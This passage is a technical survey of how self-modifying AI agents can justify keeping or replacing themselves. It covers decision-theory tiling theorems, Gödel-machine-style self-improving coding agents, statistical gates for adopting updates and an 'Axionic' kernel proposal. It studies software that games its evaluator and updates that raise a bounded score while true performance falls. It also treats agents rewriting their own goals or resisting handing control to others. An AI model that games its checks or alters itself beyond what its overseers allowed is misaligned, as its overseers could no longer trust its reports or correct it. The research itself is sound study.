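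UDT 1.0 considers each turn separately. If the agent assigns probability 0.8 to pressing red on the other turn, whatever it does on this one, then red is worth 0.8 × 5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × 10 = $2. It presses red on both turns and gets $5. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it finds that green on both turns pays $10. Dai had assumed that choosing the best action for each observation would produce the best overall policy, as he explains in a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes. He introduced UDT 1.1 in 2010 after finding that this assumption was wrong.

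### The first two theorems

In Demski and colleagues' model, some actions are self-modifying. Each one fixes how the agent responds to certain other observations, and has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but does not modify the agent. For a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the counterpart is pretending to solder.

Every policy then has an *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Suppose a robot would press red on Tuesday, but its policy is to solder on Monday so that it will press green instead. Its effective policy is to pretend to solder on Monday and to press green on Tuesday.

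A tiling theorem has to exclude environments that punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues do this by assuming *Policy Fairness*, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Success may then depend on what an agent does but not on how it thinks. For example, an environment may penalise an agent for walking east, because any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++.

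Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because every such policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because UDT 1.1 makes only one decision and so no part of the agent has to trust another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out as an algorithm. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs. After that, it only looks up the output that the best mapping assigns to each input. With two actions and 100 possible observations, there are 2¹⁰⁰ mappings to compare, or about 10³⁰. A real agent has to leave some of its thinking until the situation arises, and under Vinge's principle a tiling theorem must allow for this.

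UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open, but it can fail in cases like the button example. If the agent could press green on the first turn and also rewire itself to press green on the second, it would expect $10 from doing both, compared with $4 from its best action without rewiring. The second theorem therefore adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*: if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in that policy is at least as good as the agent's own action at the same point.

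Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that observation, which is an ordinary action, is then as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the supposed strict preference.

Policy Coordination assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to explain. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

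### The third theorem

In the third theorem, which again concerns UDT 1.0, the agent reasons about its own decision rule. The theorem replaces the earlier assumptions with five others. These involve two decisions, called here the present one and the later one, although the model does not represent time.

- *Limited Self-Modification:* a self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, and the response it fixes is an ordinary action.
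- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its ordinary counterpart together with the response it would have fixed.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* the agent expects at least as much from leaving the later choice to a maximisation as from the best specific pair of present and later actions.
- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the later action which is best by itself is also the later half of the best pair.
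- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that its later action will be the one UDT 1.0 selects. It need not know which action that is.

Let V(a) be the expected utility of doing a now, and V(a, b) the expected utility of doing a now and b later, both under the agent's prior. Let m be a self-modifying action that fixes the later response f, and let m′ be its ordinary counterpart. Below, a ranges over ordinary actions now and b over all later actions.

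1. V(m) = V(m′, f). This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. V(m′, f) ≤ max V(a, f), taking the best a. The counterpart m′ is one of the ordinary actions, so the best of them is at least as good.
3. max V(a, f) ≤ max V(a, b), taking the best a and b together. The response f is one of the possible later actions.
4. max V(a, b) ≤ max V(a, "the later half of the best pair"). This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. The right-hand side of step 4 equals max V(a, "the later action that is best by itself"). By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same action.
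6. This equals max V(a). By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take the action so described, so the description adds no information.

Together, the steps show that V(m) is at most max V(a). Some ordinary action is therefore at least as good as rewriting itself.

The quotation marks in steps 4 and 5 indicate that the agent reasons about a later action under a description, without having worked out which action fits it. Similarly, someone may know that a raffle prize will go to "the holder of the winning ticket" without knowing that the winning ticket is number 17. The theorem respects Vinge's principle because the agent reasons in this way.

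The button problem violates Action Coordination because the best second press, considered by itself, is red, while the best pair of presses is green and green. The theorem therefore does not apply, which is correct because this agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that Limited Self-Modification is a severe assumption. They think they can weaken it considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. The model also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work. *Communication & Trust*, a later paper by Demski, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls that paper an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026). In working notes posted as abramdemski (2025), he traces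 it to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT might communicate with one another.

### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Suppose that the agent has two possible later actions, worth 0.9 and 0.3, and that its present action makes no difference to these values. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but it has not run that computation and is only 80 per cent sure that it will select the better action. Leaving the choice open is then worth

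0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

If the agent rewrites itself now to take the better action later, it gets 0.9, so it prefers the rewrite. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this case out, because it requires the agent to value leaving the choice open at 0.9 or more. In this example, any doubt about the later selection violates the assumption. At 99 per cent confidence, leaving the choice open is worth 0.894, so the agent still prefers the rewrite.

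The assumption is thus much stronger than the truism that a maximisation picks the option with the highest value. The agent must also assign the correct value to the chosen option before it knows which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They admit that the assumption is "almost a violation" of Vinge's principle, since the agent need not foresee its actions but must estimate their value as well as if it did.

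The assumption holds easily for a logically omniscient agent, which already knows which action the maximisation will select. But to satisfy Vinge's principle, a theorem must also cover agents that lack this knowledge.

An overconfident agent also satisfies the assumption, because the inequality only sets a lower limit. If the agent in the example wrongly valued the open choice at 0.95 when its later self was only 80 per cent reliable, it would decline to force the better action and lose 0.12 on average. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent leaves itself unchanged, but doesn't show that the agent is right to do so.

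The later decision also uses the same prior p as the present one. As in the model of Everitt and colleagues, a later self can respond to a new observation but gains no better beliefs from further computation. To allow for such gains, the theorem would need a theory of how computing changes beliefs. (The proof also nests one expectation inside another, so p has to describe itself. Demski and colleagues suggest the probabilistic reflection principle for this, although no program can compute such a p.)

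### Beliefs that change through computation

Demski and colleagues look to logical induction for the missing theory, but logical induction does not combine easily with UDT. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. An agent that always acted on those prices would ignore everything it worked out later. The agent should therefore act as if it had updated, except where it has a reason to keep the prior.

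A variation on counterfactual mugging gives an example of such a reason. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and Omega lets the agent watch 18 demonstration tosses. If all 18 land heads, the chance of heads on the toss that counts is 19/20.

In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing exactly these 18 heads. Paying has an expected value of 0.95 × (−$10) + 0.05 × $100 = −$4.50, so the agent should refuse. It should pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11.

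In the other version, Omega pays on tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying when asked, averaged over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen. Being willing to pay after 18 heads therefore raises the chance that Omega pays on any tails, even after a different demonstration. For each unit of probability the agent gives to seeing 18 heads, this willingness costs $9.50 and brings in 0.5 × $100 = $50, so the agent should pay.

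In both versions the agent applies UDT 1.1 with its original prior. It acts on the evidence in the first version because Omega's prediction takes the same evidence into account. More generally, UDT behaves like an updating agent in a situation if its choice there has a negligible effect on the probabilities of other situations and on what happens in them. Demski and colleagues want the same to hold for the results of computation, but have not yet found conditions that ensure it.

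Another problem is that a policy responds to observations, but an agent that has only thought for longer has observed nothing new. The proposed fix is to treat the agent's whole list of prices as an observation, so that a policy assigns an action to each possible list. But a sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence a logical inductor prices today, so the agent has no sensible probability for it.

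Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy called Bayesian logical induction, which Demski and colleagues describe in an appendix. It leaves the prices of short sentences alone, apart from rounding, and assigns new prices to the long ones. The main requirement is

today's price of φ = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × (price of φ in Q)

where Q ranges over the possible price lists. Suppose φ costs 0.6 today, and tomorrow's list will put it at either 0.8 or 0.3. The first list must then have probability 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. When the new list arrives, the agent conditions on it and adopts its prices. A change of mind that came from further thinking thereby takes the form of an ordinary Bayesian update, and the list serves as the observation that UDT needs.

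The construction is incomplete. Its requirements allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, and such an agent gives probability zero to every change that actually happens. UDT also needs sensible estimates for conditions of the form "I do a when my price list is Q", which are very long sentences too.

Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further conditions would help. The first is that the estimate for A + B should equal the sum of the estimates for A and B. The second, proposed by Martín Soto, is that an agent confident of a general statement should be confident of each of its instances, however long. Demski and Soto had earlier found conditions under which some version of UDT is possible for a logical inductor, but it was not a good version and no tiling theorem followed. In February 2026 Demski was still looking for his next tiling theorem, according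 to *Coherent Care*.

### Errors that shrink with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an online note from 2026, keeps the third theorem's chain of reasoning but allows the agent to be wrong about its later choice. The note is anonymous and shows no sign of peer review, so its results need more caution than a published paper's.

It first weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the open choice fall short of the best specific pair by up to some amount ε. The error enters at step 4, and the later steps are equalities, so it passes through to the end without growing:

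V(m) ≤ max V(a) + ε

For the agent that is 80 per cent sure of its later selection, ε is 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12. The agent may still prefer to rewrite itself, but by at most 0.12.

To make the error shrink, the note turns to the *boundedly rational inductive agents* that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define. Such an agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time it chooses an option, estimates the reward and then receives one. It also considers a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two requirements:

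- On average, and in the long run, its estimates do not exceed the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendations. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further behind the promises in total.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that grows without limit when summed over all rounds, so even one with little money eventually gets another trial. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating for ever.

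In a repeated version of the two-door example, with 100 rescaled to 1, the safe payment is 0.6. Suppose B picks the paying door nine times out of ten and no efficient method can predict when it will fail. The hypothesis "hand over to B and expect 0.89" does better than its promise in tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimates are at least 0.89, and its rewards must be at least as high as its estimates on average. The same reasoning applies to every promise below 0.9, so the agent learns to hand over in almost every round. It needs no proof about B, but the result holds only in the limit, and the agent aims only at the reward for the current round.

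The theory also handles a problem that a logically omniscient agent can't solve. One option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know its choice and prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent never sees the reward from the option it rejects. It learns that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes it, so it settles on the first.

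In *Tiling Without Omniscience*, the agent estimates the value of each pair of a present and a later action, then picks the pair with the highest estimate. The note argues that the average gap in value between the best pair and the chosen one approaches zero over time, as does the agent's average preference for rewriting itself.

Large errors can still recur if they become increasingly rare. Suppose the agent prefers rewriting itself by a margin of 0.12 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and by zero in all other rounds. After 10,000 rounds, this has happened 100 times and the average margin is 0.0012. But the agent might have changed itself permanently in any of those 100 rounds.

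Learning replaces only some of the assumptions. The note's main result retains Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. It also requires the inductor to learn the relevant values reliably, and it takes over the two coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues had only conjectured to be helpful. Beyond these, it has three conditions on the decision problem:

- The present action that is really best is an ordinary one.
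- The present and later actions are independent, so that neither is evidence about the other.
- One present action is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the agent does later, and is sometimes strictly better.

Requiring the best action to be an ordinary one comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the requirement holds, the agent has no good reason to rewrite itself, and the proof only has to show that the agent's estimates eventually reflect this.

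Independence is also a demanding condition, because it rules out connections between an agent's decisions that UDT takes into account. Suppose action X is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and action Y is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. X is better in each case. But if choosing X makes the second case certain and choosing Y makes the first certain, then X is worth 0.2 and Y is worth 0.8.

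The note offers two ways to do without independence. The first requires the action the agent settles on to be the best one whatever it does later. The agent then has no lasting preference for rewriting itself, but it may miss the best policy overall. In the second, the agent commits to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. This removes all three conditions on the decision problem, but it doesn't help an agent that decides only once.

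The agent can explore without carrying out any permanent rewrites. Under Fine-Grained Fairness, a rewrite is worth exactly as much as taking its ordinary counterpart and then giving the response the rewrite would have fixed. The robot can therefore pretend to solder on Monday, press green on Tuesday, and find out what soldering would have achieved. The result depends entirely on this equivalence being exact. It also requires a list of actions short enough to try in every combination, and a more capable successor's actions are unlikely to fit on such a list.

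### Leaving a successor alone and giving it control

All of these theorems conclude that an agent does not strictly prefer to change itself, which is a different judgement from approving a new successor. A self-modifying action in the third theorem fixes one specific response, such as "open the left door". "Let B decide" is not such an action, because the response depends on a computation that only B will carry out. The theorem therefore gives no value for c, the credence that B picks correctly.

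*Tiling Without Omniscience* has the same restriction. Its argument depends on the rewritten agent using the same logical inductor as the original. If the successor has its own inductor, the note leaves open how the present agent should use its own prices to evaluate the successor's. The utility function also stays the same when the agent is rewritten. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says he can imagine a complete solution to tiling under computational uncertainty that still tells us little about when people should trust AI systems, because it would mainly cover systems whose values are fully specified.

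Even where the definition of trust does apply to B, the present agent can trust B and still be right not to authorise it. Suppose B picks the paying door with probability 0.55, and the only modification available is to make it open a particular door. Either door is worth 50 to the present agent, and B's own choice is worth 55. The present agent would therefore not modify B, which means it trusts B by the definition of Demski and colleagues. But it should not authorise B, because it can keep a certain 60 instead.

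Now suppose that B is right with probability 0.9, and that repairing a small fault in it would raise this to 0.95. The present agent would prefer to modify B, so it does not trust B in this sense. If it cannot make the repair, it should still hand over to B, because handing over has an expected utility of 90 and not handing over has an expected utility of 60.

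## Statistical certificates and bounded tests in place of proof

The direct way to estimate c, the credence that B picks the paying door, is to let B try some doors and count how often it is right. Builders of self-improving software do much the same, because they can run a rewritten program on test problems but can hardly ever prove that it is better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a coding agent that acquires a tool for running tests. The effect of even this seemingly obvious improvement depends on the task and on the training of the underlying language model, and a tool tuned for one set-up can confuse the agent in another. Their system therefore relies on coding benchmarks instead of proof.

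### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
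2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the resulting child on a coding benchmark, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can join the archive without outscoring its parent. Zhang and colleagues allowed this to keep the search from getting stuck, and the best agent on one benchmark descended from two children that scored lower than their parents.

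After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, compared with 20.0 per cent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Two restricted versions did worse. In one the original agent made all the modifications, and the other had no archive. The gains also carried over to other conditions. With a newer language model in place of the one used during the search, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks and the starting agent 19.0 per cent. (The absolute scores are now old. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, cite a later system with 78.3 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot.)

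The Polyglot figures also show a risk of choosing by test score. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Part of the best agent's drop is probably due to luck, since the top scorer among many agents is likely to have done unusually well on those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a successor to their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, addresses a mismatch between these two abilities and rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. The paper that introduced the system, *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, shows that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But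 that value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it.

Darzi and colleagues try to predict which edits are worth testing. After calibration on 96 edits, their method scores a proposed edit using its parent's results and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. On one benchmark, the agents it produced averaged 87.0 per cent, against 85.1 per cent for selection by descendants. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.87 to 4.70 points, so the difference may be due to chance. The method uses the prediction only to choose what to test next, and the final choice still depends on test scores.

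### A risk allowance for the whole series

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with lucky test scores by separating the search for a candidate from the decision to adopt it. Let r(s, z) be the score, from 0 to 1, of system s on test item z. The utility of s is its expected score on an item Z drawn from a fixed distribution:

U(s) = E[ r(s, Z) ]

The designer chooses a total risk allowance δ, such as 0.05, for all updates the system will ever make. The procedure is then:

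1. Find a promising candidate by any method.
2. Freeze the candidate, the current system, the scoring rule and the form of the test.
3. Reserve a share αₖ of the allowance for this attempt, the kth so far. One possible rule is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), which gives shares of δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on. They add up to δ.
4. Draw new test items and compare the two systems on them. Adopt the candidate only if the test has at most an αₖ chance of passing a candidate that is no better.
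5. Treat the share as spent, whatever the result.

The probability of ever adopting a candidate that is no better is then at most δ. The proof adds up the risks of the separate attempts, which need not be independent. If the same U applies throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change raises it. The system might also adopt nothing, which would satisfy the guarantee.

Take the two doors, with payoffs divided by 100 so that the safe option pays 0.6. In each trial, let X be B's payoff minus the safe one, so X is 0.4 if B is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. For a number of trials n fixed in advance, Wu and colleagues give the lower bound

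L = (average of X) − √( 2 ln(1/αₖ) / n )

and the present agent accepts B if L is above zero. Suppose that δ is 0.05, that this is the first attempt, and that B is right in 18 of 20 trials. The average of X is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and α₁ is 0.025. The square root comes to 0.61, so L is −0.31 and the agent refuses. The same record was enough for a Gödel machine, but only with an axiom about B's success rate that the bound does not need.

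If B is right in 90 of 100 trials, the square root falls to 0.27 and L is 0.03, so the agent accepts B. But if B were the third candidate tested, α₃ would be about 0.0042, the square root would be 0.33, and L would be −0.03, so the agent would refuse B despite the same results. Later candidates need stronger evidence because each one is another chance for a lucky result.

The guarantee fails if the agent checks this bound after every trial and stops at the first positive value. Wu and colleagues offer a betting-based test that allows such repeated checking. The agent starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λX after each trial, for a fraction λ fixed beforehand. If B is no better than the safe option, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. With λ at 0.5, each correct pick multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each mistake by 0.7. After 18 correct picks in 20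 trials, the wealth is about 13, below the 40 needed on a first attempt. Seven more correct picks in a row would take it past 40.

Small improvements take many trials to confirm. Under the fixed-sample bound, 263 trials give a B that is right 90 per cent of the time at least a 0.9 chance of passing on the first attempt. If B is right 63 per cent of the time, its advantage is a tenth as large, and it needs about 26,000 trials for the same guarantee.

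### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on settings for a numerical integration program, where they could calculate every true score. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds. When the system adopted any candidate that looked better on eight trial tasks, 76.5 per cent of the series included at least one change that was no improvement. With the full procedure, none did, and the average final score rose from 75.8 to 77.7 per cent, but the procedure needed about nine times as many comparisons. However, testing each candidate at a level of 0.05, with no shared allowance, also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the full procedure.

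The shared allowance gives a guarantee that separate tests lack. In simulated series with noisier evidence, it reduced the proportion of series with an error from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. However, nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, and it also rejected a larger number of useful changes, so the final scores were lower.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and tested whether to replace it with a candidate trained further at a lower learning rate. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of images, the candidate alone was right 3,941 times and the current model alone 954 times, so the system adopted the candidate. A second candidate, trained from the new model, had been 0.43 percentage points more accurate than that model during development. On new draws, however, it alone was right 401 times and its parent alone 405 times, so the system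 rejected it. A later check on separate images measured a gain of 12 percentage points for the first candidate and 0.04 for the second. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate. Wu and colleagues now call their earlier, longer learning runs exploratory because the records are not enough to establish that the adopted changes passed a valid test.

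The guarantee covers only changes that do not alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of risk already used. Wu and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions, including a fixed limit on the new evidence in each attempt, the system will almost surely adopt only finitely many changes. The descending chain of theories had a similar limit, but here the bound on the number of changes is far too large to matter in practice.

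### No automatic gate accepts exactly the improvements

A statistical test may occasionally make a mistake, and it may miss small gains. To prove that no gate avoids both kinds of error for all programs, Moser and colleagues use a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if program p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. A candidate q improves on p if J(q) is greater than J(p). A gate V examines the pair (p, q) and always halts with a decision. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Theorem 1 states that no gate is both:

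1. Take any gate V, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own code.
3. V always halts, so q does too.
4. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0. V has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
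5. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The candidate q is good exactly when the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues see q as the formal counterpart of software that games its evaluator, because q succeeds by predicting the gate's decision.

They also acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed p that scores 0, "improves on p" is one of these undecidable properties. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate. It also works for other scores, such as expected reward, if the score depends only on what a program computes and can take two values, one better than the other.

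A searcher receives the code of a program that generates proposals, and has to return one improvement if there is any. Moser and colleagues show that no searcher that always halts can do this for every generator, even though the job seems easier than a gate's. They construct a generator whose first proposal, q, outputs 0 if the searcher returns q and 1 otherwise. All its other proposals are copies of p, which scores 0. If the searcher returns q, it has returned a failure. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, and the searcher has returned either nothing or a copy of p.

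Random decisions do not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every pair. A deterministic program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be sound and complete, which Theorem 1 rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an opponent from constructing q, but q still exists. The theorems do not cover gates that consult a person.

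These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out useful gates. Each guarantee is trivial to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### Why proof-checking gates miss infinitely many improvements

A gate that accepts a candidate only with a valid proof of improvement is sound if its proof system is, but it cannot be complete. Moser and colleagues explain this by comparing what programs can list. A program can list every pair that such a gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs. No program can list all the true improvements:

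1. Suppose a program could, and let q be a program that outputs 1.
2. The pairs on the list that contain q would then give every program p that scores 0.
3. To find the score of any program p, one could run p and wait for it to output 1, while also watching for it to appear on the list. One of the two would always happen.
4. This would decide whether any program eventually outputs 1, which Rice's theorem rules out.

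The gate therefore misses some improvements. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could complete its list by adding them by hand. With this score, the difficulty is in proving what the old program, p, scores. If the new program, q, scores 1, running it is enough to show this. But p may score 0 because it runs forever, and no proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

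### Time limits, and a score that rises as performance falls

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees for a bounded score, which counts a success only if the program finishes within T steps. The searcher also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. It can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first with a higher bounded score, or report that there is none. The self-referring candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the searcher as part of its own computation, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

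But repeated improvements in the bounded score can make the true score worse. Take six tasks. The true score is the number a program eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within T steps. The first program, p₀, solves all six correctly but waits T + 1 steps before each answer. Each update makes one slow task fast and makes the program fail another:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
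|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts all three updates by its own standard. The bounded score rises from 0 to 3, while the true score falls from 6 to 3. No candidate needs to refer to itself or try to deceive the gate for this to happen. A statistical certificate for the bounded score would not prevent it, because every update does raise that score.

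Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating the system with a longer limit. In the example, any limit long enough to include the late answers would reveal the loss at once. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses can grow if the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

### Rewrites that outgrow the data

Some rewrites enlarge the range of patterns that a learner can represent. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when such a learner can still rely on its data. Their example is a classifier that divides points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree. With degree d, it can match any labels on any d + 1 points. If it can keep raising the degree, it can fit any finite set of data, even randomly labelled points, so a perfect fit is no evidence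 that it will classify the next point correctly.

The VC dimension of a family of predictors is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that the family of all predictors an agent might reach through its own rewrites is reliably learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A family is reliably learnable if some sample size is enough, whatever the source of the data, to get close to the family's best predictor with high probability. Limiting the VC dimension of each version of the agent separately does not guarantee that the combined family is learnable, because an endless series of one-predictor families, each with a VC dimension of zero, can together fit anything.

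The proposed rule sets two conditions for a rewrite. It must stay within a family of limited VC dimension, fixed before the agent sees the validation data. It must also reduce the error on those data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the family, and τ is the required gain. If ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, a fall in measured error from 0.30 to 0.25 is just enough, because the old predictor's true error is likely at least 0.28 and the new one's at most 0.27.

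With high probability, every accepted rewrite then reduces the true error by at least τ. Unlike Wu and colleagues' procedure, this rule can reuse the same validation data, because ε covers every predictor in the family at once.

The results assume that all data are drawn independently from one unchanging source. They concern guarantees that hold for any such source, and Wang and colleagues note that large modern models often learn well without such guarantees. The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. If it can rewrite them, something else has to check those rewrites, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to solve this regress.

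### What the score has to stand for

With these methods, the present agent can estimate the value of letting B act, without having to predict B's choices or prove anything about B's decision rule. But it needs a score that it can compute or sample before the handover and that reflects what will matter afterwards. The certificate for the image classifier, for instance, covers accuracy on one fixed pool of images, and Wu and colleagues say that a change in the source of the data would need a new argument. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make an agent's faults worse with each generation.

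Suppose B is right in 90 of 100 trials and passes the test on the first attempt, but is right only half the time once it has control. The certificate may be valid, because it concerns B's performance in trials. But handing over is worth only 50, so the present agent should have kept control, which was worth 60. More trials of the same kind would only make the present agent more certain that B is right 90 per cent of the time in trials.

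## Whether authorisation can do without a forecast of outcomes

Even a valid certificate for B's trials does not establish what B will do once it has control. *Beyond Vingean Reflection*, a reader's summary of a post from December 2025, describes a wider objection to the usual ways of approving a successor. Under these methods, the present agent need not predict the successor's actions, but it still approves the successor because it expects good results. This is also true of proof-based schemes, where the expected result is a goal the agent has proved the successor will achieve.

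The objection is strongest where the present agent could not make sense of the results. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a more capable successor has to decide what to do in situations the initial agent can't understand, and must respect the goals of an agent it can see is inconsistent. They compare this to an AI system trying to help a toddler, who may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may think about the world in terms that make no sense. By choosing its questions, the system could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Demski and Garrabrant therefore see a problem beyond the risk that a successor might be malicious, because we also don't know what it would mean for it not to be.

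In the two-door example, the present agent knows the possible payoffs of each door. Suppose that B, once in control, finds a third door leading to something for which the present agent has no concept. The present agent could still assign a value to "whatever B does about the third door", but that value would depend on how the present agent's goals apply to things it cannot describe.

### A core that every successor must keep

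The Axionic writings propose that the present agent should authorise successors without considering outcomes. They are self-published, and Axio Archive's *All Posts* gives axionic.org as their source. David McFadzean wrote the founding paper, dated 14 December 2025, with the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. Much of the detail here comes from a reader's notes. Their index, *Axionic Papers*, describes them as interpretations, not the authoritative source.

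Under this proposal, the present agent checks only whether a change preserves the "Sovereign Kernel", the structure an agent needs in order to evaluate changes to itself. According to *Reflective Stability and the Sovereign Kernel*, the notes on the founding paper, the kernel has three parts:

- *Reflective control:* no irreversible self-modification bypasses the agent's evaluator.
- *Diachronic authorship:* the later agent is a continuation that the present one has authored.
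- *Semantic fidelity:* the agent keeps its standards for judging whether an interpretation is coherent, even if its picture of the world changes completely.

E(s, m) is the value of making change m in state s, and it is undefined if m would destroy the kernel. The agent picks the change with the highest defined value, so it never picks one that destroys the kernel. This is the whole proof of the "Reflective Stability Theorem". According to the notes, the real difficulty is specifying and enforcing the kernel.

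The theorem describes agents built to choose in this way. *The Reflective Stability Theorem* (2025), posted the day before, makes the much broader claim that any agent capable of coherent self-modification will preserve its kernel. *Sequence 12* (2026) summarises the argument: evaluating the kernel's destruction requires the kernel, so the machinery would destroy itself during the evaluation. But the agent evaluates the change beforehand, while its kernel is intact, just as people can judge while alive whether something is worth dying for. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues also uses its present utility function to score futures in which its later self is useless.

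As *Boundary Conditions for Self‑Modification* (2025) describes the proposal, an agent may replace its strategies, world model, hardware and even its goals. It may not delete its model of itself, hard-code a single policy, fix its utility at a constant or permanently give ultimate control to a process that cannot reflect. An Axionic agent would therefore refuse the Simpleton Gambit, which a utility maximiser should accept. But it could let an arsonist turn its love of books into a wish to burn them, if the agent could still reflect on its goals and had made no binding commitment against the change.

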